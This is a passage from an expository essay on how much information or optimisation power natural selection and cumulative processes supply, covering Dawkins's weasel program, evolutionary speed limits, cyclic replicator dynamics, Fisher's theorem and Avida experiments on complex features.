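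How much a step gains depends on both the change it makes and the state it inherits. In Dawkins's weasel program, 729 of the possible phrases have at least 27 of the 28 characters right: the target itself and the 28 × 26 phrases with one error. Correcting the last error therefore gains log₂ 729, or about 9.5 bits. Suppose that correction changes the first letter to M. The same mutation in a phrase with no correct characters would gain only 0.6 bits, because about 65% of random phrases have at least one character right. In a phrase with 13 correct characters, it would gain 4.6 bits.

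The gains also add up to 133 bits only if the baseline stays the same throughout. One could instead compare each correction with the other changes possible at that moment. When all 28 characters are wrong, 28 of the 728 possible changes help, so a helpful one has 4.7 bits of improbability. When only one character is wrong, one change in 728 helps. The 28 successive corrections then total about 168 bits. Both totals are correct. The first compares the target with a random phrase, and the second with the result of 28 random changes to a phrase that starts completely wrong. Those changes would usually alter some characters twice and leave others untouched, so they would produce the target even less often than random typing.

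### The weasel's bit budget

Dawkins's first run took 43 generations. If each generation had 100 copies, the run produced 4,300 phrases. The best of 4,300 independent random phrases would typically have six characters right and score about log₂ 4,300, or 12 bits. Dawkins's run, which bred each generation from the best phrase of the one before, reached all 133 bits.

The chained run and the run with fresh draws both selected one phrase out of 100 in each of 43 generations. Each selection is worth at most log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits, so the maximum over the whole run is about 286 bits. With fresh draws, the first generation gains 6.6 bits and the other 42 together add only 5.4, because a later winner is useful only if it beats every earlier one. Doubling the number of fresh-draw generations would add only one bit. The chained run gained about 3.1 bits a generation.

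The choice supplied and the improbability gained are therefore different quantities, although the first limits the second. Picking one copy out of 100 can make a given phrase at most 100 times as likely to be the next parent as picking at random would. If every generation starts from the previous winner, these factors multiply, so after t generations the target is at most 100ᵗ times as likely as it would be without selection. Without selection, its probability stays at 1 in 27²⁸ if the run starts from a random phrase and the copying errors favour no character. To make the target certain, 100ᵗ must be at least 27²⁸, which takes at least 21 generations. Dawkins's run took 43. If each generation instead draws fresh random phrases, the factors only add, so 43 generations make the target at most 4,300 times as likely.

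One lucky generation can still gain more bits than choosing a copy supplies. The last correction gains 9.5 bits, while choosing the right copy supplies at most 6.6. But if each copy has one random error, and the computer keeps the old phrase until a better one appears, the last correction will take nearly eight generations on average. Choosing copies may supply about 50 bits in that time.

### Limits of about one bit a generation

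Biologists asked how fast selection can add information long before the weasel program. In *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution*, Kimura (1961) defined genetic information as the negative logarithm of the probability that it would occur by chance, which is close to the measure used here. According to the physicist David MacKay, Kimura gave two arguments that selection adds at most one bit a generation, if the population can double in that time.

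Suppose that one organism in 1,024 has a certain combination of traits, every organism leaves two exact copies of itself, and half the young die. The share of organisms with the combination can at most double in each generation, so it needs ten generations to reach the whole population. The probability that a random member has the combination has then risen from 1 in 1,024 to 1, a gain of ten bits, or one bit per generation.

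Higher fertility raises the limit. In *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, Yudkowsky imagines two parents with 16 children, of whom all but two must die or fail to reproduce. He counts this as three bits of selection pressure and calls it the speed limit on evolution. Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, defends a limit he first derived in 1995. If a mating pair has N offspring on average, information grows in the long run by less than about log₂(N/2) bits a generation, so the limit is also about three bits when N is 16.

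Worden counts information in visible traits, not in DNA. A species in which everyone has blue eyes has one bit more than a species in which half have blue eyes and half brown. Halving the spread of body weights also adds one bit. All the traits under selection share the limit, so he expects the design of the brain to gain less than one bit a generation. A species can exceed the limit for a short time. For example, if moles had switched off their eyes but kept the genes for them, their descendants could regain the whole organ within a few generations.

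Actual rates should be well below the limit. Worden considers a new sense organ that requires 40 bits and raises fitness by 20%. Only about one animal in 10¹² would have all 40 bits right by chance, so the organ has to evolve in stages, perhaps ten stages of four bits, each raising fitness by 2%. A four-bit improvement that one animal in 16 already has takes about 130 generations to reach half the population. The ten stages therefore take about 1,300 generations, a rate of 0.03 bits a generation.

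Worden also uses the limit to argue against the proposal by Noam Chomsky and others that one sudden event gave humans the mental operation behind grammar. In a breeding population of about 2¹³ people, the chance that someone acquires 24 suitable bits at once is about 2¹³ × 2⁻²⁴, or 1 in 2,048. This shows how little a single step can usually do, but it does little to refute the proposal, because Worden sets the threshold for dismissing an event at one chance in a billion.

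### Sexual recombination

MacKay obtained a much higher rate in 1999 for organisms that reproduce sexually. In his model, a genome has G sites, each good or bad, and fitness is the number of good ones. The population doubles in every generation and the fitter half survives. The population gains up to about one bit a generation through mutation alone, but it can gain something like √G bits when recombination mixes the genomes of two parents.

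Suppose each genome has G = 10,000 sites, each good or bad at random. The genomes then have 5,000 good sites on average, with a standard deviation of 50. The fitter half averages 5,040, so a generation gains 40 good sites although only half the young have died. One death can remove many bad sites, because the animals that die have more of them than average. *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution (post summary)* similarly argues that if the average number of harmful mutations is N, removing the worse half of the population lowers it by around √N. Mating then reshuffles the genomes and restores much of the variation, so selection can do the same again.

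A good site can be worth less or more than one bit of optimisation power. Half of all random genomes have at least 5,000 good sites and about 21% have at least 5,040, so the first generation gains only 1.2 bits. If three quarters of the sites are already good and mating has fully reshuffled them, the next round of selection adds about 35 good sites, worth about 55 bits. MacKay's high rate therefore doesn't depend on his way of counting, but most of it becomes available only after earlier generations have produced an improbable population.

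There are about 10²⁹ ways to choose which 50 of 100 young will survive, so that choice can supply up to 96 bits to the population as a whole. In an asexual population, most of those bits are wasted on lineages that later die out. Sexual reproduction can combine the results of selection from many lineages in one descendant.

Worden replies that MacKay's assumption of additive fitness is "absurd". The enzymes in a chain of reactions depend on one another, so their effects on fitness at least multiply, and a complex organ may fail if one detail is wrong. He also objects that only a privileged observer could tell which sites are good, and he can't think of any way sex would help a new trait spread faster.

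In Worden's own example, if each of the ten improvements to the sense organ is useful without the others, a sexual population can spread all ten at once, in about 130 generations instead of 1,300. If each improvement is useful only after the one before it, as with Yudkowsky's mutations A and B, Worden's figure of 1,300 stands. The disagreement is mostly about how genes interact. Multiplying effects are no great obstacle on their own, since ten improvements that each contribute a factor of 1.02 can spread independently. An organ that does nothing until every part is right would support Worden's case much better.

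### Gaining information and keeping it

Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, derive a more general limit. They compare what a population becomes under selection with what it would have become without it. If an outcome u has probability ψ(u) with selection and φ(u) without, the information is

D = Σ ψ(u) log₂[ψ(u)/φ(u)].

If selection makes an outcome certain when its probability would otherwise have been 1 in 1,024, D is ten bits. This answers Worden's complaint about the privileged observer, because nobody has to label the sites as good or bad in advance.

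D can describe a whole history of populations as well as the final one, and Hledík and colleagues divide the information in a history in two ways. It equals the information in the starting population plus selection's influence in each later generation, and it also equals the information in the final population plus selection's influence on the route to it. The information gained by the end therefore can't exceed the sum of selection's influences over all the generations, and it is smaller if selection also influenced the route, for example by speeding up the spread of a variant that would have spread anyway.

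The information gained in one generation is at most

kNC, where C = Σ x w log₂ w.

Here N is the population size, x is the share of each genotype, and w is its fitness relative to the average. The number k is 1 for asexual organisms and 2 if selection affects the choice of both parents. If half of an asexual population has a relative fitness of 1.1 and the other half 0.9, C is about 0.007 bits. In a population of 1,000, the limit is then about seven bits a generation.

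The factor N is missing from the older limits. Hledík and colleagues explain this with a new variant in a population of 100, which has a 1% chance of spreading to everyone without selection. If only its carrier may breed, the variant takes over in one generation. That gains 6.6 bits, and C is also 6.6, so the gain is one bit per unit of C. Very weak selection raises the variant's chances only slightly, but it can gain up to N bits per unit of C, because it biases chance events that would have happened anyway. Kimura and Worden left chance out of their calculations, so they got something like the figure for the strongest selection.

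With a population of 10,000 and modest differences in fitness, the new limit would allow 600 bits a generation, enough to specify a tenth of the human genome in a million generations. Hledík and colleagues think that much information is unlikely to have accumulated, because some selection was probably strong and changing conditions may have undone earlier gains.

Selection also has to preserve earlier gains. If Dawkins's computer kept copying the finished phrase, it would have to keep discarding miscopied versions, though every generation would gain zero bits. Adding up the gains can therefore leave out necessary work done by a step. In populations, selection and mutation eventually balance, so the information stays constant while less fit organisms keep dying.

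Weak selection also keeps more information per unit of cost. In one simulation, Hledík and colleagues followed 40 organisms with 1,000 sites, each of which affected fitness by 1%. At equilibrium, a site had the better variant only about 67% of the time, which is 0.088 bits, so the 1,000 sites together held 88 bits. The simulation kept about 71,000 bits per unit of cost, while very strong selection with the same population size and mutation rate would keep about 1,400. Fitness in the simulation was multiplicative, which answers part of Worden's objection to MacKay, but the simulation didn't include organs that need all their parts to work.

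Populations without recombination kept less information at the same cost. Watkins likewise concludes in *Precision of adaptation* that sexual evolution has a much higher capacity than asexual evolution, but that using that capacity requires genetic codes distributed over many sites. The general question of how much information selection can keep for a given cost is still open.

### Adding up sites instead of steps

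The gains of successive steps always add up, but the information in different parts of a genome need not add up. In *How Can We Measure the Information Created by Natural Selection?*, Peck and Waxman (2025) give every possible organism a binary code word. An organism's "reproductive information" is the average length of its code word over all ways of assigning the codes, minus its average length when the fittest organisms get the shortest codes. If there are Ω possible types and Q of them are at least as fit as this organism, its reproductive information is always within four bits of log₂(Ω/Q), which is its optimisation power when all types are equally likely.

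A common shortcut can greatly overestimate how many bits selection has supplied. It counts the sites at which mutations reduce fitness and credits each with two bits, since DNA has four letters. Peck and Waxman demonstrate the problem using Kauffman's NK model with every site affecting every other. A population whose genome has five million sites starts from a random genotype and reaches a fitness peak after only about 17 beneficial mutations. Any further mutation would be harmful, so the shortcut gives ten million bits, even though selection has left nearly all of the sequence unchanged. The genotype is fitter than its 15 million neighbours, which in such a landscape corresponds to only about 24 bits.

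Interactions can stop bits from adding up in much smaller cases too. Suppose an organism has a lock and a key, each with two possible shapes, and does well if they match. Two of the four combinations work, so a matching pair has one bit. But with the lock fixed, only one of the two keys works, so the right key also has one bit, and so does the right lock with the key fixed. Adding the two parts gives two bits, although the pair has only one. For this reason, Peck and Waxman warn that figures for short stretches of DNA apply only with the rest of the genome as it is, and that nobody can scale them up to the whole genome without detailed knowledge of the interactions.

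### Chaitin's comparison of three searches

The mathematician Gregory Chaitin compared exhaustive search, cumulative evolution and design on one task. His organisms are computer programs that calculate a whole number and stop. Programs that produce larger numbers are fitter, and the goal is to match the largest number that any program of up to N bits can produce. Exhaustive search needs about 2ᴺ trials. A designer who chooses the best mutation each time needs about N. Cumulative evolution, which tries random mutations and builds on each improvement, needs between N² and N³. If N is 100, exhaustive search takes about 10³⁰ trials, the designer takes about 100, and cumulative evolution takes between 10,000 and a million.

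In this model, evolution comes much closer to the designer than to exhaustive search, as one would expect on the accumulation view. But the model's assumptions favour evolution. Its mutations are programs, and a single one can rewrite the whole organism, which no change of one DNA letter can do. There is also always a mutation that would improve the organism further.

The test of fitness provides even more outside help. Some programs run for ever, and no general method can identify all of them, so Chaitin supplies an oracle, an imaginary device that correctly reports whether any program will stop. Each yes or no from the oracle provides at most one bit, so the designer's N trials are about the fewest that could supply N bits. Evolution needs more trials because many of its queries are useless, whereas the designer always chooses the right one. Both depend on an environment that supplies the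 answers. Later work on the model limits how long a program may run, so a computer can wait until the time is up instead of consulting an oracle. The target then becomes the largest number that a program can produce within the limit.

Abrahão and Zenil (2021), in *Emergence and Algorithmic Information Dynamics of Systems and Observers*, show that whether a process produces really new information depends on the observer's formal theory, since one observer may be able to derive what surprises another. But if the new information grows fast enough and without limit, every theory eventually fails to predict it. They give an evolutionary model as an example. The result is stronger than Bedau's weak emergence, but it concerns abstract systems that can run forever, and they leave its extension to biology to future research.

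### Lifetimes of learning inside a generation

One generation of selection can contain a great many learning steps. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, assumes that a human brain makes two learning updates a second, or about 1.2 billion over a 20-year generation, while the genome gets one update. Without culture, what a person learned is lost when they die. Pope calculates that if culture preserves even one part in 10,000 of what people learn, it advances about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution. He therefore argues that humanity's sudden rise is no reason to expect a similar jump in artificial intelligence, because it happened when culture removed a bottleneck that AI training does not have.

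Adding up the bits from each step shows how culture changed what learning contributes across generations. Suppose that a lifetime of learning gains 1,000 bits and that selection improves the next newborns by one bit. Without culture, death counts as a step that loses the 1,000 learned bits. After 100 generations, newborns are 100 bits ahead, all from selection, although learning has gained 100,000 bits in total. If culture passes on 1% of what each generation learns, and none of it repeats what the children would have had anyway, each generation starts 11 bits ahead of the last. After 100 generations the lead is 1,100 bits, of which learning supplied 1,000.

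Pope's estimate is less secure than his explanation, because he counts updates rather than bits. When he writes that evolution gave the brain billions of times more "optimization power", he means something like the number of updates, or the effort put in. He thinks a brain update is probably better at accumulating information than a generation of selection. That may be true if selection gains one bit a generation, Worden's figure. But if it can gain 600 bits, as the limit of Hledík and colleagues hypothetically allows, and each preserved update is worth one bit, culture is only about 200 times as fast. Much of what people learn also duplicates what others know, so a million children who learn the same language add very little to what their society can pass on.

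One critic asked whether AI systems that reason at length before answering revive the comparison with evolution, since a long inner process now runs between updates. A defender of Pope replied that training can respond to the contents of the reasoning, whereas evolution cannot write an animal's observations into the genes of its young. The system also keeps what earlier training taught it when a stretch of reasoning ends. This second difference matters more for adding up bits, because the inner process doesn't start from nothing each time.

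As with the invention of agriculture, how we divide the credit depends on the baseline. Growth and learning account for all of an adult's gains over a newborn, but many of an adult's gains over a random arrangement of nerve cells were already there at birth.

### What one would have to measure

Anyone attributing a share of the bits must first fix the ranking, the baseline and what counts as a step. They can then switch selection and inheritance on and off separately while keeping the number of trials the same. For the weasel, with 43 generations of 100 phrases, the average scores in bits would be about as follows.

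| | Pick a phrase at random | Pick the best phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh phrases each time | 1 | 12 |
| Copies of the last phrase picked | 1 | 133 |

Inheritance alone adds no bits, and selection alone adds 11. The remaining 121 appear only when each selection starts from the result of the one before, so the same number of separate selections would not have done as well. No measurement could divide those 121 bits between selection and inheritance, just as a field's area can't be divided between its length and its width.

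Separating selection from mutation raises a similar problem. *A geometric speed limit for acceleration by natural selection in evolutionary processes* (2022) splits the speed at which a population changes into a part due to selection and a part due to mutation, and so puts an upper limit on how much selection can speed up change at a given moment. But many later improvements may depend on a mutation that makes little difference at that moment.

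In living things, the baseline is the hardest part to obtain. Biologists have begun with gene expression, the amount of product a cell makes from a gene. Hledík and colleagues cite experiments in yeast and the bacterium *Escherichia coli* that measured the expression produced by random stretches of DNA. The results approximate what evolution would produce without selection, so they can be used to estimate how improbable a natural level of expression would be without it. To measure how much of that improbability depends on accumulation, an experimenter could let some populations evolve normally and restart others from the original DNA in every generation, with equal numbers of births and equally strong selection in both. In species that learn from one another, the experimenter could raise some of the young without experienced adults, which would remove what earlier generations had learned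 but leave the genes unchanged.

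## Whether the process as a whole has a single target

The gains of successive steps add up to a meaningful total only if one ranking of outcomes applies throughout. Yudkowsky describes a cycle in which three gene variants displace one another in turn. Someone who credits each replacement with one bit will count 300 bits after 300 replacements, but the population will be back to the variant it started with, so the gain is zero by any fixed ranking. If evolution were always like this, every step could be an improvement by its own standard, but the whole process would have no optimisation power.

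### Rock, paper, scissors

A hypothetical large population of asexual organisms has three types, called rock, paper and scissors, with shares r, p and s. The organisms meet at random. As in the game, paper beats rock, scissors beats paper and rock beats scissors. A win adds 1 to an organism's growth rate, a loss subtracts 1 and a tie changes nothing, so the game is zero-sum. Rock's growth rate is s − p, paper's is r − s and scissors' is p − r. The population average, r(s − p) + p(r − s) + s(p − r), is always zero.

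Replicator dynamics is a standard model of selection in continuous time, in which a type spreads if its growth rate is above the average and declines if it is below. Here that gives

dr/dt = r(s − p), dp/dt = p(r − s), ds/dt = s(p − r).

If the population starts with 50% rock, 30% paper and 20% scissors, the growth rates are −0.1, 0.3 and −0.2, so paper spreads. Once paper is common, scissors does best, and once scissors is common, rock does.

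The product of the three shares never changes, as *The Replicator Dynamics of Zero-Sum Games Arise from a Novel Poisson Algebra* (2021) points out. The proportional growth rate of a product is the sum of the proportional growth rates of its factors, which here is

(s − p) + (r − s) + (p − r) = 0.

The product therefore stays at 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.03. It would be zero if a type died out and 1/27, or about 0.037, if the shares were equal, so neither can happen. Instead the population moves to 20% rock, 50% paper and 30% scissors, then to 30% rock, 20% paper and 50% scissors, and then back to the start. Each share swings between about 18% and 52%.

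No function of the shares can rise all the way round this loop, because it must have its old value when the population returns to its starting point. The average growth rate doesn't rise at any point on the loop. Flint's definition of an optimising system also excludes the loop, since a disturbance moves the population to a different loop and nothing brings it back.

*From Darwin to Poincaré and von Neumann* (Boone and Piliouras, 2019) proves a more general result for zero-sum games of this kind with any number of types. If some mix of all the types is an equilibrium, almost every population returns arbitrarily close to its starting point, infinitely often. Otherwise, some types die out. With more than three types, the returns need not be exact, and according to *On Coexistence of Conservative Replicator Dynamics with Four Strategies* (2026), it is largely unknown whether exact loops exist.

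Exact loops are also fragile. *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games* (2026), which studies a related model, notes that an arbitrarily small change to the dynamics can turn every loop into a spiral. *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (2008) explains that in finite populations, chance pushes the shares outwards, towards the loss of a type. We should therefore not expect exact loops in nature. The model is useful as a counterexample to the idea that a series of locally successful steps must be heading towards a target.

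### What a ranking requires

Stephen Fowler, who writes about AI safety, uses evolutionary cycles to argue that evolution is not "conservative". In physics, a field of forces is conservative if it is the slope of a single function. For a ball on a hillside, that function is the height of the ground. Fowler contrasts this with a theme-park river where underwater fans push floating visitors round a circuit. Any one stretch could be mistaken for a downhill slope, but a closed circuit can't run downhill all the way round. His biological example is the side-blotched lizard, whose throat colours appear to shift in a repeating cycle. He says that if evolution can cycle like this, it has no underlying goal that it is optimising towards.

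This is right about a pure cycle, but a process can have a ranking without being conservative in the physicist's sense. Water swirling down a plughole circles the drain, but its height still falls, so its positions can be ranked by height.

The same can happen in the game. If a loss costs only half a point, the proportional growth rate of the product rps becomes

½[1 − 3(rp + ps + sr)].

This is positive unless the shares are equal, so the product now rises on every path and the population spirals in towards an equal mix. The average growth rate does not always rise. It dips very slightly at 50% rock, 20% paper and 30% scissors, for example, so someone who checked only that rate would miss the ranking.

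A lineage can also cycle in one trait while it improves in another. If the lizards' eyesight improved while their throat colours cycled, the population would never return to exactly the same state, and one could measure optimisation power by ranking states according to eyesight. The colour cycle would neither add to the total nor cancel it.

### Fisher's theorem

R. A. Fisher's "fundamental theorem of natural selection", published in 1930, seems to guarantee a ranking. According to the theorem, fitness increases at a rate equal to the genetic variance in fitness. Since a variance can't be negative, average fitness should never fall. *Wright's adaptive landscape versus Fisher's fundamental theorem* (2011) recounts that Sewall Wright often used the theorem to describe populations climbing the nearest fitness peak.

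Average fitness does sometimes fall, however. *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness* (Birch, 2015) describes a 1964 model with two interacting genes, in which selection lowers average fitness and the population settles far from any peak. This can happen because offspring inherit new combinations of genes, and a gene that helped a parent may be harmful alongside different genes. When fitness depends on how common each type is, a population can even settle at a fitness minimum.

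The theorem survived because biologists had misread it. *Fisher's 'fundamental theorem' made clear* (Price, 1972) showed that Fisher was describing only the part of the change that he attributed to natural selection. He attributed the rest to the environment, in which he included the climate, overcrowding, other species and interactions between genes. The relevant variance is also only the part due to the summed average effects of single genes.

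The rock-paper-scissors population illustrates the difference. To find Fisher's part, one fixes each type's growth rate at its present value and lets only the shares change. At 50%, 30% and 20%, the shares are changing at rates of −0.05, 0.09 and −0.04, so average fitness would rise at a rate of

(−0.05)(−0.1) + (0.09)(0.3) + (−0.04)(−0.2) = 0.04.

This is the variance in growth rates. But the growth rates also change, because more paper lowers rock's growth rate and raises that of scissors. That effect contributes −0.04, so the total is zero.

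In Price's words, natural selection acts to increase fitness under "the conditions that existed an instant earlier". Because the standard keeps changing, he adds, average fitness is about as likely to fall as to rise. This didn't trouble Fisher, who thought average growth had to stay near zero most of the time anyway, or a species would die out or overrun the earth.

Selection is the only process at work in the rock-paper-scissors population, so it is responsible for the −0.04 as well as the 0.04. This supports Birch, who rejects the interpretation that selection always pushes upwards and the environment sometimes pushes back. The theorem therefore gives a direction for each instant but not for the whole process.

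### Organisms that act as if they were maximising

In *The simplest formal argument for fitness optimization* (2008), the biologist Alan Grafen says that when biologists call an animal well designed, they mean that it has the best of the features available to it, such as the best shape of eye. Since they are not talking about the average fitness of a population, he thinks evidence that this average can fall doesn't show that they are wrong.

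Grafen aims to prove mathematical links between changes in gene frequencies, which he describes with the Price equation, and an optimisation problem. In the simplest case, the problem is to choose, from a set Φ of possible phenotypes (bodies and behaviours), the phenotype φ with the greatest f(φ), the number of eggs or sperm that contribute to the next generation. If every organism in a population does equally well, so that selection changes nothing, and if giving any one organism a different phenotype from Φ would not make its genes more common, then every organism already has the best phenotype in Φ. Grafen admits that this result is obvious, but he spells it out so that he can extend the proof to harder cases, such as those involving uncertainty.

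Grafen's result describes a population that selection can no longer change. It doesn't guarantee that a population will reach that state. Grafen says that one can state an optimisation problem without claiming that the population solves it. His simple model also leaves out social behaviour, so an organism's success in the model depends only on its own phenotype.

Both limits matter in rock-paper-scissors. At an equal mix, every type has a growth rate of zero, so no organism would gain by being a different type. But a population that starts anywhere else circles the mix without reaching it, because each organism's success depends on the others. Sarkar similarly objects in *Formal Darwinism* that when fitness depends on the frequencies of types, it is implausible that selection maximises anything closely related to fitness.

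Birch concludes that looking for a universal principle of maximisation may be a mistake. He suggests finding principles that hold under certain conditions and then showing that a particular trait evolved under those conditions. This seems the best use of Grafen's results too. They are more relevant to the shape of an eye, which works about as well whatever eyes other members of the population have, than to a colour that is useful only while it is rare.

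### Targets that move

One reader replied to Fowler that evolution does optimise locally if the environment changes slowly enough. Selection can stay close to a target that moves slowly. If the best leg length for an antelope increases by 0.01 millimetres per generation, and selection closes a tenth of the gap between the average length and the best one in each generation, the gap will settle at about 0.1 millimetres. If the best length increased by 1 millimetre per generation instead, the gap would settle at about 10 millimetres. In both cases one can say how well the legs suit present conditions, but they suit them better in the slow case.

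Even a fast-changing environment can provide a stable ranking of strategies if it changes in a regular way. *Acceleration of Evolutionary Processes by Learning and Extended Fisher's Fundamental Theorem* (Nakashima and Kobayashi, 2021) models organisms whose heritable strategy is a set of probabilities for developing into different types. If the environment varies at random with fixed probabilities, each strategy has a definite long-run growth rate, and one strategy is best.

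For example, suppose that wet and dry years are equally likely. One type of plant leaves three offspring in a wet year and one in a dry year, while another does the reverse. A lineage that always produces the first type grows in the long run by a factor of √3, or about 1.73, per year. One that produces equal numbers of both types doubles every year. Selection among the types reverses whenever the weather does, but the long-run ranking of strategies stays the same, so the whole process has a target that can't be seen in any single year.

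This reply doesn't work for rock-paper-scissors, because there the organisms themselves move the target. If every win and loss counted for a hundredth as much, the target and the population would both move a hundred times more slowly, and the population would follow exactly the same loop. The reply works when the target moves slowly compared with how fast the population can follow it, which is more likely if something other than the population is moving the target.

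Desmond (2017), in *Selection in a Complex World*, divides such cycles into parts. He defends selection as a cause, against the statisticalists, by treating it as a tendency towards a stable equilibrium. His difficult case is a fish population in which rare colours have the advantage, as in Glennan's pond of water bugs. He regards this as a succession of selection processes, each tending towards an equilibrium that it never reaches. Similarly, the population heads for all paper while paper is the fittest type, and later for all scissors. This may be enough to defend selection as a cause, but it gives the whole cycle many targets instead of one.

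### Whether a process can have a goal

Biologists often describe organisms as agents with goals. They might say that a cactus grows spines to keep animals from eating it, although a cactus has no intentions. According to Wilson's review of *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), the book's author, the philosopher Samir Okasha, thinks that treating the products of selection, such as organisms, as agents is often well founded. He thinks that treating selection itself as an agent tends to go too far and cause confusion.

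Okasha requires unity of purpose before treating something as an agent. An organism's traits must have evolved because they contribute to one overall goal, the organism's own fitness. A cactus's spines and roots, for example, both help the same cactus to survive and reproduce. Natural selection as a whole is much less unified, since it favours speed in cheetahs and also in the gazelles that escape them. Okasha also finds no general theoretical proof that selection maximises fitness, so he thinks biologists have to show by observation that a trait is well adapted.

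Unity of purpose isn't perfect in organisms either. In some flowering plants, mitochondrial genes make the male parts sterile, which helps those genes spread but is not a goal of the plant. Wilson observes that, on a strict reading, few organisms would satisfy Okasha's condition. People also have conflicting desires and we still call them agents, so he suggests treating unity as a matter of degree. If he is right, an evolutionary process could have some unity too, for instance while a single lineage is evolving better eyes in a stable environment. Okasha's preference for organisms would still be reasonable, because their parts usually succeed or fail together. For example, a lizard can be well organised for its own reproduction even while the frequencies of different throat colours in its population rise and fall in a repeating cycle.

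### Learning systems that train against each other

Engineers sometimes train two programs against each other, and the pair can go in circles although every update is an improvement for the program that makes it. Suppose that one program controls a number x and tries to make the product xy small, while the other controls y and tries to make it large. With a step length of 0.1, gradient descent for the first program and gradient ascent for the second give

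x′ = x − 0.1y, y′ = y + 0.1x.

Each update would help the program that makes it if the other program stayed still. But together the updates move the pair around the point where both numbers are zero, the game's only equilibrium. One circuit takes about 63 updates and leaves the pair about 37% further from that point than when it started. Boone and Piliouras describe the same outward drift in zero-sum games generally when learning happens in separate steps instead of continuously.

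Something similar can happen in a generative adversarial network, in which one neural network makes fake images and another is trained to tell them from real ones. Another of Fowler's readers described how the first network may find an image that fools the second, switch to a different image when the second learns to recognise it as fake, and eventually return to the original.

Training of this kind doesn't always get stuck in a loop. A reader reminded Fowler of AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself and became extremely strong even though its opponent changed with every update. Fowler replied that the example had substantially reduced his confidence in his argument, since AlphaZero's training should count as optimisation under any reasonable definition. A changing opponent therefore doesn't show that a process has no target. Fowler also accepted that similar training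 on a different game might get stuck in a loop.

A process that never settles can still match its equilibrium on average. In the rock-paper-scissors population, rock's proportional growth rate is s − p, the share of scissors minus the share of paper. Rock has the same share at the end of a loop as at the beginning, so its growth rate averages zero over the loop, and scissors and paper must have equal average shares. The same reasoning applies to the other pairs, so each type averages one third. This is the equilibrium mix, even though the population is never in that state.

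### Looking for a function that rises

One can test whether a process has a single target by looking for a function that rises along every observed path. No such function exists if the process returns to an earlier state, or if two separate paths together form a loop, as when type A replaces B and then C in one population, and C replaces A in another. If there are finitely many states and the observed changes form no loop, such a function always exists.

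The description of each state has to include everything that affects what happens next. Suppose a lizard population regains its old mix of colours, but its predators have meanwhile learned to hunt differently. The combined state of lizards and predators has not returned to what it was, so a function that includes the predators might have risen throughout.

A function that rises along every path is weaker evidence than a loop. The number of generations since the start rises along every path, but calling it the target would explain nothing. A useful function also has to pass Yudkowsky's test for a ranking, ideally by predicting how populations with other starting points will change. Even then, reaching the target may not be an achievement. If a loss in rock-paper-scissors subtracts more than a win adds, the product of the three types' shares falls whenever the population is away from the equal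 mix, so a ranking that places smaller products higher fits perfectly. The population rises in that ranking as it swings closer and closer to eliminating each type in turn.

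## Experiments that separate accumulation from the steps

Dawkins's weasel program loses most of its power if every batch of phrases starts afresh, but the way Dawkins defined its score guaranteed this. Researchers have run similar tests on systems whose results they couldn't be sure of in advance, including self-copying programs, bacteria and neural networks. The tests keep the update step the same, or nearly so, and change what lets one step build on another. Some remove the inherited starting point, and others the rewards for intermediate stages.

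### Programs that copy themselves

In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues evolved populations of small computer programs in a system called Avida. Each program is a loop of instructions, drawn from 26 kinds, that copies itself with occasional random errors. A population holds 3,600 programs, and every new copy replaces an existing one. The ancestor had 50 instructions, 15 that copied the program and 35 that did nothing.

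The programs need energy to run their instructions, and they get more of it if they can perform logic functions on strings of 32 binary digits. The hardest of the nine functions is EQU, which compares two strings and outputs a 1 wherever they match and a 0 wherever they differ. NAND, which outputs 0 if both inputs are 1 and 1 otherwise, is the only logic operation a program can carry out with a single instruction. If a function needs at least n NAND operations, performing it multiplies a program's energy by 2ⁿ. The simplest functions therefore double the energy, and EQU, which needs five operations, multiplies it by 32. The shortest program for EQU Lenski and colleagues could write had 19 instructions, and it couldn't copy itself.

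EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations when the environment rewarded all nine functions, and in none of 50 when it rewarded only EQU. The populations without intermediate rewards tested more genotypes, about 21.5 million each compared with 12.2 million, because their programs tended to be shorter and to reproduce faster. Together they tested over a billion genotypes without finding EQU, while the others found it about once for every 27 million tested. The difference between the two groups is far too large to be luck, but zero in 50 doesn't prove that EQU was out of reach without intermediate rewards, since a success rate of 6% per population would still produce no successes about one time in twenty.

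Mutation, inheritance and selection for faster copying all continued in the populations that failed. They had lost only the rewards for simpler functions, much like a weasel program that rewards only the complete phrase. The result therefore equally supports the view that the power comes from the environment and the view that it comes from accumulation. Lenski and colleagues did not run the opposite test, which would keep the intermediate rewards but restart every generation from the ancestor. That test would almost certainly fail to produce EQU, because building it from the ancestor would take about 16 mutations, and a copy of the ancestor had 0.225 on average. The chance of 16 in one copy was well below 1 in 10²⁰.

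Lenski and colleagues built useful intermediate stages into their experiment. They argue that evolutionary theory requires such stages, so an experiment on the theory has to include them. That is fair, but it means that the experiment can't establish how often nature provides them. It does give some evidence on how complete the set of stages has to be. In 36 further environments, the researchers withdrew the reward for one or two of the simpler functions, covering every function and every pair. EQU evolved in 124 of 360 populations (34%), and at least once in every environment, so no particular stage was essential.

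### Harmful mutations on successful paths

In one population, Lenski and colleagues traced every ancestor of the program that was most common at the end. EQU appeared at the 111th step in this line, counting only the generations in which a program differed from its parent. Of those steps, 45 raised fitness, 48 left it unchanged and 18 lowered it. Most of the harmful mutations had small effects and may have survived because the same lineage soon gained something useful.

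Two of the harmful mutations in the line cut fitness by more than half. One of these, at step 110, destroyed the program's ability to perform NAND. Only two programs ever had this genotype, but the next mutation in the line produced EQU. Reversing the mutation from step 110 removed EQU, so the harmful change had been necessary. The mutation just before EQU was harmful in five of the 23 successful populations, and in three of those five, EQU depended on it.

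Elster's argument that selection can't take a detour through a worse form assumes that the worse form dies out before the next mutation arrives. In Avida it usually did, but occasionally the mutation came first. This required no foresight, since the programs that had lost NAND gained nothing from what their descendants would do. But it makes it harder to credit steps one by one, because step 110 has a negative number of bits under any ranking based on current fitness, even though the result depended on it.

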